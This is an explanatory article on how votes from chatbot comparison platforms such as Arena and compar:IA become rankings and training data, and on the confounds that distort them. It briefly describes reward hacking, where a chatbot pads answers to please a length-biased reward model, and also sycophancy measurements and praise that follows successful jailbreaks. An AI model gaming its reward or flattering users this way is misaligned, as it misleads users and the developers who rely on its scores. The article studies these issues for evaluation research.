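# Confounds in human preference data from chat and comparison platforms

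## How votes on chatbot answers become training data and rankings

Human preference data records which AI answers people like better. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a cover letter or an itinerary for a week in Portugal, can't be marked right or wrong like a sum, so developers ask people to judge the answers. Developers use these judgements to rank models and to train new ones to write the kind of answer people choose.

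Usually, a user writes a prompt, reads two answers to it and picks one. The prompt, the two answers and the choice make up one comparison, which platforms often call a battle. The largest public platform for comparisons is Arena. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena.

Anyone who uses the votes wants them to measure some target quality, such as correctness, usefulness, or the satisfaction a user would still feel on reflection. But people also vote for an answer because it is longer, or because the other one refused the request. Such an influence becomes a confound when it varies with the target quality or with which model wrote the answer, because an analyst can then mistake its effect on the votes for the effect of the quality or the model. If the most accurate model on a platform also writes the longest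 answers, nobody can tell from the vote counts alone how much of its lead comes from accuracy.

### The path of a single vote

Arena users write their own prompts. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explained in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the platform's founders wanted requests that resemble real use. The site draws two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. Users can vote immediately or keep chatting until they prefer one, and the 2024 design also had buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues asked users to compare answers instead of scoring them out of ten because they doubted that so many strangers would use a scale consistently.

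After a user votes, the site shows the models' names and draws two new models for the next answer, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. Users can also pick two models by name to compare, but Arena's *FAQ* states that only votes on anonymous models count towards the ranking.

The basic ranking uses only which two models were compared and which one won. LMArena's published ranking software included a short program that rebuilds a leaderboard from a public dataset, and it loads only the names of the two models and the winner, not the prompt or the answers. Two votes for the same model over the same opponent therefore look identical, even if one user ran the code in each answer and the other glanced at the formatting. Arena can add back some of the missing information, as it does with style control, which includes presentation features (measurable properties of an answer's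 surface, such as length or bold text) in the calculation.

Developers can also use the full record, including the text, to improve their models. Arena's *How It Works* says the company shares some user feedback with developers "to help them build better models for people like you". Developers also test unreleased models on the site under code names, and the April 2026 policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* provides for sharing conversation data from those tests with them.

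A developer can use such data to train a reward model, which learns from people's past choices to predict which answer they would choose. The reward model then scores new answers without a human reader, and the developer adjusts the chatbot to make its answers score higher. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A related method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs of answers people compared.

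The scores are only as reliable as the votes they are based on. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward by exploiting its flaws instead of improving the target quality. For example, if a reward model has learned that long answers win, a chatbot can easily score high by padding its answers.

### Where the judgements come from

By mid-2026 Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. Its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, and in October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Its revenue comes from AI developers and other firms that pay for evaluations. In January, LMArena (2026), as Arena was then called, listed OpenAI, Google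 and xAI among the companies that use its evaluations to improve their models for "user preferences". Angelopoulos told The Next Web (2026) that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human labelling for AI training. Arena therefore earns income from companies whose models it ranks, and some of those companies use its data to improve their scores.

Outsiders see only a small part of this data. In a January 2026 funding post, LMArena reported 50 million votes since May 2025 and 145,000 comparisons released as open data, or about three for every thousand votes.

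The French government runs a platform of the same type, compar:IA, which Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe in *compar:IA* (2026). Between its launch in October 2024 and February 2026, it gathered over 600,000 prompts, 89% of them in French, and more than 250,000 votes. Users need no account and are not paid. The votes are open to anyone, but the answers of proprietary models and some open ones can be used only for analysis and evaluation, not for training other models.

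compar:IA also lets users react to individual messages in a conversation. These reactions resemble the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that chat products place under an answer. A thumb is a verdict on one answer with no rival beside it, so each user supplies a private standard of what is good enough, and the developer cannot see what a better answer would have looked like. The two signals can still feed one ranking: compar:IA's leaderboard combines votes with reactions.

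Ordinary chat logs also contain users' judgements of answers, even without votes. A user who writes "no, I meant the other file" is correcting the previous answer, and one who moves on to the next step of the task may have accepted it. Somebody has to interpret such follow-up messages before they can serve as labels. Silence is particularly hard to interpret, since satisfied users and users who gave up may both stop typing. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of logs from the founders of Arena, contains conversations without votes, and Chiang and colleagues considered it unsuitable for direct use in ranking studies for that reason.

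The oldest arrangement is paid annotation, in which a company hires people to compare answers. The company can specify what annotators should look for, but each annotator has more influence on the data. Chiang and colleagues list 338,704 conversations from 143 people in the AI company Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (HH-RLHF), against 243,329 conversations from 90,051 users on their own platform, Arena, in January 2024. The Anthropic data averages almost 2,400 conversations per person, compared with fewer than three on Arena. One annotator who likes bullet points could therefore noticeably affect the Anthropic data, while many users would have to share that preference to have a similar effect on Arena.

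### Three stages, and a way in at each

However people give their judgements, a dataset of comparisons comes about in the same order. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, write it as a product of three probability distributions:

$$\Pr(p, r_A, r_B, y) = \Pr(p)\cdot \Pr(r_A, r_B \mid p)\cdot \Pr(y \mid r_A, r_B, p)$$

Here *p* is the prompt, *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are the two answers, and *y* is the label recording which answer won. A prompt arrives, models answer it, and a person chooses between the answers. Each of these three factors can change while the other two stay the same, and any of them can introduce a confound.

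Science and education account for about 32% of the prompts on compar:IA, which Termignon and colleagues link to its heavy use in schools and universities. They expect more than 1.5 million students to reach the platform during 2026 through a national digital-skills course. Both models in a comparison answer the same question, so neither gets an easier one, but the mix of questions across comparisons determines which strengths count. As the share of homework questions grows, a model that explains fractions well can rise in the ranking without improving. Similarly, a model that collects its votes in exam season is judged on a different mix of questions from one added in August. A prompt artefact is a pattern in votes that comes from which prompts people ask or how they word them. Termignon and colleagues call positions on their own leaderboard indicative rather than definitive, partly because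 of such artefacts.

The answers that people compare limit what a dataset can reveal. Movva and colleagues use the term *measurable preferences* for the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ. If both answers are always formal, no number of votes can show whether people like formality. They compare two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's collectors sampled answers from 21 models at a high randomness setting, and the answers differ in style, tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's collectors asked a single model for four answers with diverse values, and these differ in what they recommend.

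Developers can also influence the answers on Arena, because its April 2026 policy lets them choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Users are then voting on the combination of the model and its instructions. A setup effect is a pattern that comes from how a platform generates, pairs or displays answers, or collects votes.

The last step is the choice between answers. Movva and colleagues call the features that predict it *expressed preferences*, and these depend on who is choosing. Anthropic's annotators tend to favour an answer that deflects an unethical request, while the strongest preference among Arena's voters is against refusals. Developers commonly pool the two datasets, so they may train on labels that contradict each other. Voters also differ in what they can check. For example, someone who cannot read Python has to judge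 two scripts by something other than whether they run.

The finished data don't show at which stage a pattern arose. Suppose that longer answers win 60% of the time. Voters may like length, the better models may happen to write more, or most users may have asked for essays. Movva and colleagues say that the features they find correlate with people's choices, but they cannot be sure that the features cause those choices. They add that a model can learn from a correlation whether or not it is causal, so a developer cannot dismiss a pattern just because nobody has shown that voters respond to it.

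### From wins to ratings

To turn millions of choices into a leaderboard, a platform needs a statistical model. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), adopted the Elo system from chess, which revises two players' ratings after every game. Ratings of that kind never settle, as Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil note in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. The platform later moved to the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and fits one rating per competitor to all the results at once. The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their coefficients, written ξ:

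$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

The software searches for the coefficients that make the recorded wins and losses most probable. Only differences between coefficients enter the formula, so the software can set one coefficient to zero and measure the others relative to it. Arena shows some pairs more often than others, especially pairs that include new or leading models, so it gives less weight to votes on pairs it was more likely to show.

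Win odds are the probability that an answer wins divided by the probability that it loses. On the chess scale, a gap of 400 points means tenfold win odds:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give each model 50%, a 100-point lead gives the stronger model 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it 91%. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the published ratings as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1,000, to bring them into the range of chess ratings. A 400-point lead then means tenfold odds only if the coefficients are base-ten logarithms. The first formula uses the natural exponential, so its coefficients have to be multiplied by 400/ln 10, or about 174. Multiplying them by 400 would give a 400-point lead odds of only 2.7 to 1.

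In a hypothetical example, two models give equally correct and useful answers, but one always writes the longer answer, and voters choose the longer answer 60% of the time. That model's win odds are 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, which puts it 400 × log₁₀ 1.5, or about 70 points, ahead on the chess rating scale. Leaderboard readers would take the lead as a sign of better answers, although it comes only from length.

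Now suppose the concise model is slightly better and wins 55% of votes when both answers have the same length, an advantage of about 35 points. If the two effects add up on the rating scale, the wordier model still leads by about 35 points, and the leaderboard ranks the two models in the wrong order.

The ranking is wrong here because one model writes the longer answer more often than the other. If both did so equally often, voters' preference for length would still affect individual votes, but it would cancel out of the rating gap between two equally good models. Developers commonly train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula too, but they score each answer's text instead of rating each competitor, and the longer text would still win 60% of the time. A dataset can therefore rank models fairly and still train a reward model to favor longer answers.

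### Noise, taste and spurious preference

Some votes reflect random noise, such as a misclick, an arbitrary choice between two answers of nearly the same quality, or a user in a hurry. These accidents favour neither side, and in a large sample they average out. Arena waits for at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. In the invented example, 1,000 votes between the two equal models would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49 to 93 points for the wordier one's lead. With 100,000 votes, the interval would be ten times narrower, about 68 to 73. The extra votes make the estimate of 70 more precise but don't move it towards zero, the correct lead if only substance counted.

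Arena shows confidence intervals beside its ratings, and LMArena has since added a range of ranks for each model. Both measure only uncertainty from random noise, so they don't widen when people share a voting habit.

Noise has one lasting effect, which is to shrink the rating gaps between models. If a tenth of all voters click at random, a model that would win 60% of the votes wins 59%, and its lead drops from 70 points to about 63. Collecting more votes does not correct this. But because random clicking only moves every gap towards zero, it does not by itself put two models in the wrong order.

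Some preferences for presentation are genuine. Someone cooking from a phone with wet hands has good reason to prefer numbered steps to the same recipe in a single paragraph, because the numbering makes the answer more useful. Collecting more votes measures this preference more precisely, which a developer who cares about usefulness would want.

A spurious preference is a regular pattern in votes that does not reflect the quality the votes are meant to measure. For example, suppose one answer explains a tax rule incorrectly under neat headings, while another explains it correctly in plain prose. Voters who cannot check the rule take neatness for competence and choose the first answer. Because many voters share this habit, the bias does not average out as votes accumulate, and the spurious preference only looks better established.

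The cook's vote and the taxpayer's vote may look identical in the data, since both are recorded as a win for the formatted answer. The three columns of the ranking file can't distinguish them. Even the full text isn't enough to tell whether a vote is spurious, because that depends on what the votes are meant to measure. A developer who has never stated a target therefore has no grounds for calling any part of the wordier model's 70-point lead an error. If the target is factual correctness, the whole lead is spurious, because the two models in the example are equally correct. If the target is the answer that users pick on first reading, the lead is an accurate measurement. If the target is users' considered satisfaction, part of the lead is spurious, and finding out how much would require asking the voters later whether the extra length was worth reading.

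## Checking the prompts: what users asked and why

A developer can start checking the votes without reading any answers, by asking whether the prompts resemble the use the data should represent. Someone building an office writing assistant, for example, can learn very little from votes on riddles and dares, however carefully people voted.

### People who came to test and people who came for help

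Two public logs, both begun in April 2023, each contain about a million conversations. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) released conversations from the website that hosted Arena. It describes most of the site's visitors as hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) gave the public free use of the models behind ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations.

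WildChat's users made longer and more practical requests. Their messages averaged 296 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 70 in LMSYS-Chat-1M, and 62% of a sample of English conversations began with a request for writing help. On the Arena site, most questions were about coding and software, and three of the 20 topic groups that Zheng and colleagues found were unsafe requests. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains no votes, but the same site collected Arena's early votes, so the dataset's prompts show what many of those voters were judging.

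What a vote means depends on why the user wrote the prompt. Someone who asks whether a kilo of feathers weighs less than a kilo of lead already knows the answer and votes on whether the models get it right. Someone who types only "write something nice" has not said enough for either model to do well, so the vote records which guess the user happened to like. Arena's voters tend to dislike refusals, so someone who dares the models to insult a politician may vote for whichever one complied, even with no use for the insult.

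Zheng and colleagues found that on trivial prompts, users' votes hardly distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. They had GPT-3.5 score Arena prompts from 1 to 10 for how well they would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness, then looked at users' votes between GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. GPT-4 won 52% of the time on 50 prompts that scored above 8, but only 22% on 50 that scored below 2. With samples this small, each figure could be off by more than ten points, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

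WildChat is also an imperfect sample of everyday life. An automatic moderation tool flagged 6% of its user messages as toxic, twice the rate in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted to hide what they asked, and that hosting the service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, brought in many users from the IT community.

### What the follow-up messages were worth

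Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used both logs to find out whether developers can train models on what users write after an answer. They looked for praise and for four kinds of complaint: the user rephrases the request, says the answer is wrong, explains how to correct it, or asks for something missing. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the rest.

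The amount of feedback found depends heavily on the definition. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. *WildReward* (2026), which had another model sort 10,000 follow-ups from the same log, found explicit feedback in only about 18%. A request for more detail is a complaint under the first scheme but may well be neutral under the second. The automatic labels were also rough. In fully hand-labelled conversations, annotators agreed with only 30% of GPT-4o-mini's negative labels.

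For the training experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote new answers to three sets of 20,000 prompts from each log. One set came from random conversations and another from conversations where the user had complained. For the last set, GPT-4o-mini also saw the old answer and the complaint. Liu and colleagues trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on the new answers and had GPT-4 grade them on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users.

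| Log and trained model | MT-Bench: random prompts | MT-Bench: prompts with complaints | MT-Bench: complaint shown | WildBench: random prompts | WildBench: prompts with complaints | WildBench: complaint shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Vicuna | 6.37 | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, Mistral | 6.02 | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.19 | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
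| WildChat, Mistral | 5.96 | 5.77 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Showing the complaint did better than random prompts in three of four cases on MT-Bench but worse in all four on WildBench, where Vicuna fell below the 26.0 it had scored before any training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already spell out what the user wants, so a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. They also tried encouraging answers that drew praise and discouraging those that drew complaints. This barely changed Vicuna's score on MT-Bench and lowered it on WildBench.

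They conclude that the usefulness of feedback is largely tied to the quality of the user's initial prompt. They scored prompts on specificity, complexity and five other traits. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, random prompts average 0.31, prompts that led to complaints 0.23 and prompts that led to praise 0.18. Many of the praised answers were responses to jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, and the user was encouraging the model to continue. "Great job" in that log can therefore mean that a jailbreak worked. In WildChat, the three averages are nearly equal, at 0.31, 0.32 and 0.33.

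This is good evidence that praise from testers is hard to interpret, but weaker evidence that prompt quality determines what a model gains from training on complaints, because none of the training runs compared good prompts with bad ones. Training on WildChat's complaints lowered the WildBench scores even though those complaints followed prompts of normal quality.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the view that such feedback is a poor signal. They asked models to repair flawed answers with and without the user's complaint. On 1,000 cases from real conversations, a larger model fixed the reported problem 89% of the time with the complaint and 70% without it, while a smaller model did so 53% of the time with it and 26% without. But when only the answer written with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge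 preferred that answer in just 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller one's. AI grading may therefore have hidden some of the benefit of feedback in Liu and colleagues' results too. The findings on repairing individual answers may not carry over to training a model, and on the real conversations human checkers agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed.

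### When the wording carries the signal

Wording can leave a pattern in preference data even when the topic stays the same. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, tested one form of this with short statements such as "I am a woman." In the experiments they put the statement at the start of the answer, although the term "query prefixes" in their abstract suggests the user's prompt.

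They trained reward models on Reddit advice threads, where upvotes decided which of two comments counted as better, and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. In the first test, a reward model compares an answer *a* to a question *q* with itself, under two different prefixes:

$$w = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D} M(q,\; p_1 + a,\; p_2 + a)$$

*M* is 1 if the model prefers the version with prefix *p*<sub>1</sub> and 0 otherwise, so an unbiased model should average 0.5. A model trained on legal advice chose "I am a woman." over no prefix 98.8% of the time and "I am a man." over no prefix 93% of the time, so a first-person opening seems to help by itself. Only the comparison between the two prefixes isolates gender, and there the model chose "I am a woman." 90.5% of the time.

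The second test adds the prefixes to two different answers. Without prefixes, the model agreed with the Reddit votes 79% of the time. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered agreement by 18 percentage points, and adding "I am black." lowered it by 15. On the Anthropic data, the models preferred answers with no prefix. The underlying language models had different preferences before training, and training on the Reddit data made those preferences similar, which suggests that the data is their main source. Kumar and colleagues greatly reduced the loss of accuracy by adding copies of each training example with random prefixes.

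These results don't show that the wording of prompts sways voters on a chat platform, because the prefixes were in the answers and reward models did the judging. To test prompts, an auditor could put the prefix before the question, leave both answers unchanged and count how often the reward model switches its choice. Some switches would be right, because "I am ten years old" is a good reason to prefer a simpler explanation. A switch would be harder to justify if the prefix gave the user's gender and the question was about tenancy law, since gender rarely affects which account of the law is correct.

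### Sorting and counting the prompts

An auditor should classify prompts by purpose as well as task, because a user who asks for a sonnet about cheese may want it for a birthday card or may be testing the model. The prompt often doesn't show which, so the scheme needs a "cannot tell" category. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excludes WildChat conversations tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable before sampling. That suits a study of ordinary use, but a developer who wants to know how a model handles provocation needs those conversations.

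Zheng and colleagues found two topic groups full of near-identical prompts and suspect that scripts submitted them in bulk. It helps to count users as well as prompts, because a small group can send many copies. One copied jailbreak prompt appears 3,903 times in WildChat but came from only 211 users. A later, larger release of WildChat has such large spikes in traffic that *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only conversations from before September 2024.

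Two papers report different rates of repeated prompts in Arena's data, but they count repeats differently. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) compares prompts by exact text and by similarity of meaning, and reports high rates of repetition within months and substantial rates across them. This repetition also matters for developers who train on Arena prompts to gain rank. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that more than 99.9% of prompts occur only once within a given pair of models, and that removing repeats barely changes the margins. But it identifies prompts by Arena's question ID, so the same words under two IDs would count as two prompts. A popular prompt can also recur across many pairs without recurring within any of them.

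First turns need to be analyzed separately from later ones because both the prompts and the results can differ. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) finds that users in LMSYS-Chat-1M tend to put adversarial and explicit prompts early in a conversation, while Liu and colleagues found that complaints are common in later turns. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that models trained on WildChat follow-ups with its best method had a win rate of 60.3% on first turns and 52.6% on later ones. Most of that difference is lost in the overall figure of 54.9%.

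### Reweighting to the intended use

Once the prompts are sorted into categories, an auditor can calculate what the result would have been with a different mix of prompts. In this invented example, models A and B are compared 1,000 times without ties, and the developer wants an assistant for office work.

| Type of prompt | A's win rate | Share on the platform | Share in office use |
|---|---|---|---|
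| Test questions | 60% | 60% | 10% |
| Writing | 42% | 25% | 60% |
| Practical questions | 45% | 15% | 30% |

A's overall win rate is the sum of its win rates, each multiplied by that type's share of the prompts:

$$\text{Platform: } 0.60(0.60)+0.25(0.42)+0.15(0.45)=53.3\%$$

$$\text{Office: } 0.10(0.60)+0.60(0.42)+0.30(0.45)=44.7\%$$

With the same votes, A leads by about 23 points on the chess rating scale under the platform's mix of prompts and trails by about 37 under the office mix. To get the second result, the auditor weights each vote by its prompt type's share of office use divided by that type's share on the platform. The weights are one sixth for a test question, 2.4 for writing and 2 for a practical question. The reweighted result is less precise because it depends mainly on 400 of the 1,000 votes. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3.1 percentage points to 4.4, but B is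 still ahead even with the wider margin.

The developer may not know the exact office mix. If writing stays twice as common as practical questions, A leads only when test questions make up more than about 41% of the prompts, so a developer who is confident that the office share is lower can choose B. The auditor should fix the categories before anyone sees the results, since an auditor who tries enough groupings may find one that favours either model. Reweighting also assumes that the votes within each category would hold for office workers' prompts, but a tester's request for a cover letter may differ from a job-seeker's.

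### The case for unscripted prompts

A platform could avoid much of this work by giving everyone the same well-designed questions, but it would lose the requests that no designer would think of, such as the one in WildChat that reads, in full, "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975". People do write to chatbots this way, and a model that handles only tidy questions will disappoint them. On compar:IA, where Termignon and colleagues offer users optional prompt suggestions, fewer than 6% of queries use one.

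Letting users choose their own prompts also produces variety. LMSYS, the group behind Arena, sorted the platform's prompts by topic and found 600 clusters, the largest with only about 1% of the prompts. Spontaneous prompts can score nearly as high on quality as curated ones. Random prompts from both logs average 0.31 on Liu and colleagues' quality score, compared with 0.32 for LIMA, a carefully curated training set.

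These are strong reasons to keep unscripted prompts, and Zheng and colleagues left repeated and low-quality ones in their release to reflect what people had sent. But unscripted prompts represent only the people who used the platform. Reweighting lets a developer keep all the prompts and still adjust for who used the platform and why, as long as the log contains enough prompts of the kind the developer needs. If the log has only a dozen questions from nurses, weighting them heavily only amplifies the noise in those dozen votes, and the developer has to collect more such questions.

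## Checking the setup: how answers were produced, paired and shown

Even when the prompts are suitable, votes can mislead if a model's settings differ from the ones its users get, or if its answers usually appeared first. An auditor can check for such setup effects at each stage in order, starting with the model, then the pairing, the display and the user's choice.

### Which model wrote the answer

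A model's name on a leaderboard doesn't specify several settings that affect its answers. These include the system prompt and decoding settings such as temperature, which control how randomly the model chooses each word. Many recent models also have a reasoning budget, which limits how much they work through a problem before answering. The developer may also update a model without changing its name, and one developer entered a version on Arena that differed from the model it released.

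The reasoning budget alone can move a model several places on a leaderboard. Scale AI runs SEAL Showdown, which ranks models by votes from users of its own chat application. In its *SEAL Showdown* post on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the company reports testing the model with low, medium and high budgets. With style control, these entries ranked 14th, 19th and 21st respectively, although larger budgets do better on other benchmarks. Without style control, low and medium tied for 18th and high came 20th. A fourth entry, the GPT-5 Chat model used in ChatGPT, tied for first with style control. A dataset that labelled all four "GPT-5" would mix a joint first-place model with one of the lowest-ranked entries.

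Platforms such as SEAL Showdown get their answers through an API, a connection that lets software send prompts directly to a model. Many people instead use the developer's chat website, which may add instructions, tools or a choice between models. In ChatGPT, OpenAI routed requests to different GPT-5 models and switched users to smaller versions once they reached their usage limits. The API gave developers direct access to the reasoning model.

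In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much the route matters by sending identical prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through the API and through the chat website. Their nine benchmarks covered general knowledge and reasoning, social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy, the tendency to side with whoever is asking. They ran every question five times by each route, with memory off and a fresh browser for each trial. They turned off tools such as web search, and where they couldn't, they told Gemini not to search. They sent each prompt by both routes within seconds, and removed formatting from the answers before grading them.

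API answers scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher than website answers (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). The gap ranged from 1.9 points for Gemini 3 Flash Thinking to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. For comparison, GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points when both ran through the API. Of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, 42 showed a significant difference, and the website scored higher in two of those.

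Much of the average gap across benchmarks comes from the sycophancy test, without which it would fall from about 3.5 points to 2.4. The test presents a personal dispute in two versions, with right and wrong reversed, and checks whether the model sides with the writer both times. The systems avoided siding with the writer both times in 79% of cases through the API and 67% on the website. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 73% and 44%. This test is especially relevant to preference data because voters may like a model that takes their side.

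The route also affected how the systems ranked. The average correlation between the API and website rankings was 0.52, where 1 means the same order. The correlation was only 0.11 on a test where all systems scored between about 92% and 96%, but 0.96 on one where scores ranged from 12% to 63%.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour through the API. For five of the models, they added publicly circulating copies of the system prompts, but the average gap, ignoring its direction, fell only from 6.5 points to 6.4. Changing the decoding settings did not significantly affect accuracy, and changing the reasoning budget did so in only one of eight tests. The companies may serve different versions of a model on the website and through the API, but an outsider cannot verify this.

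The study measures accuracy, not votes, so it doesn't show how much the route affects a model's rating. A platform could measure this by showing users an API answer and a website answer from the same product side by side. If the route made no difference, each would win about half the time. Until someone runs that test, a developer should treat votes on API answers as evidence about the API version of a model.

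### When two models are nearly the same

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds for some pairs determine the odds for others. If model A has 2-to-1 odds of beating B, and B has 2-to-1 odds of beating C, then A must have 4-to-1 odds of beating C, or an 80% chance of winning. The formula gives the same result whether A and C come from different companies or are two versions of the same model.

In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu questioned this kind of assumption with the example of two recordings of the same piece of music. A listener comparing them can concentrate on the few details that differ, so the better recording wins more often than its general appeal would suggest. Choosing between one of them and a completely different piece depends more on taste. Similarly, if two versions of a chatbot write in the same style but one gets dates wrong, voters may choose based on that difference. The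 same mistakes may matter less when the other chatbot has a different style.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They added a multiplier *k* to the difference between two models' scores, *s*:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = k_{ij}(s_i - s_j)$$

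They set *k* to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models: versions of one model, sizes within one generation, and models of different generations from the same lab. A value above 1 means that votes between related models are more one-sided than their ratings predict. With a *k* of 1.37, for example, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and one of 70% becomes 76%.

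They also checked the result without fitting a rating to each model. For every pair of models with at least three opponents in common, they calculated the log-odds (the logarithm of the win odds) from the pair's own votes and compared them with the log-odds implied by each model's results against the shared opponents. The two calculations use separate sets of votes. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, a line fitted to one set of log-odds plotted against the other should have a slope of 1.

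| Relation between the models | *k*, 2023–24 votes (95% interval) | Slope, 2023–24 votes | *k*, 2025 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.28 | 1.24 |
| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Unrelated | 1 (reference) | 0.99 | 1 (reference) |

Bradley–Terry predictions closely match the results between unrelated models but are less accurate for related ones. Meta's Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes, excluding ties, whereas their results against other models implied 60.3%. On the chess rating scale, that is a lead of about 105 points instead of 73. The 2025 sample is much smaller, and its estimates for each kind of related model are imprecise, but the combined results for related models also differ significantly from the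 prediction.

The timing of Arena's votes does not seem to explain the effect. When Bakshi and colleagues gave every model a separate score for each week, the multiplier for versions hardly changed, at 1.36. Unrelated models that joined Arena within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. Removing duplicate prompts also made little difference.

How ties are counted matters more. Users called a tie in 44% of votes between versions and 35% of votes between unrelated models, but when they did choose, they favoured one side more strongly between versions. Counting each tie as half a win, as Arena does, lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.19. An auditor therefore needs to know how each dataset treats ties before comparing their odds.

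The reason votes between models from the same family are more one-sided is less certain. In the 2025 data, the similarity of two models' wording predicted the effect so well that knowing their family added little. In the 2024 data, family still mattered after accounting for wording. Users may focus on the few differences between similar answers, as in Debreu's example, but pooling votes from users with different tastes could also produce the pattern.

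Correcting for the effect barely changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. In the 2023–24 data, ratings moved by an average of 2.2 points and by 8 at most, and no two versions or sizes of a model changed places. The effect matters more to a developer deciding whether an update is an improvement, because the published ratings make close relatives look more evenly matched than they are. The safest remedy is to compare the two versions directly. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes estimated the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left an error of 2.5 points, no matter how many were added. A correction learned from the older votes did not clearly improve predictions of which of two related models would win in the 2025 data.

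The finding may also affect reward models, which are often trained on answers from the same model, as in Community Alignment. But a reward model scores individual answers, so a rule that fails for ratings averaged over many prompts may still hold for its scores. Bakshi and colleagues found more one-sided votes between answers from the same model in an older dataset of human judgements of summaries, but not when they used only its training portion.

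### What the user sees

Some users may favour whichever answer appears first, but randomising which model appears on the left removes almost all of this bias from the ratings. Suppose the left answer wins 55% of votes when two models are equally good. If each model appears on the left half the time, both still win 50% overall. A model that would win 60% without position bias wins 64.7% on the left and 55.1% on the right, an average of 59.9%.

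It does not correct individual votes. A 55% win rate for the left side could mean that one user in ten always picks the left answer and the rest have no side preference. The data would record those users' choices as judgements of the text. Their votes add random noise to the training of a reward model that scores one answer at a time, which shrinks the differences it learns between answers. A model trained to compare two answers in the order users saw them could learn to prefer the left one.

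An auditor should also check that the randomisation worked. If a software fault put one of two equally good models on the left in 80% of comparisons, the same bias would give that model a 53% win rate and a lead of about 21 points. On compar:IA, left and right answers win about equally often, so position seems to have little overall effect there. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) includes a constant term in the ranking calculation, which can account for a general preference for one side.

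Speed is harder to control, because the slower model is slower wherever its answer appears. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, describe a coding platform that displays neither answer until both are ready. They did this because they worried that users would favour the faster model, but they did not measure that bias. Scale AI found the opposite pattern on SEAL Showdown, which displays both answers as the models write them. Longer loading times there were associated with more wins. The company suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that an unmeasured factor could explain the link.

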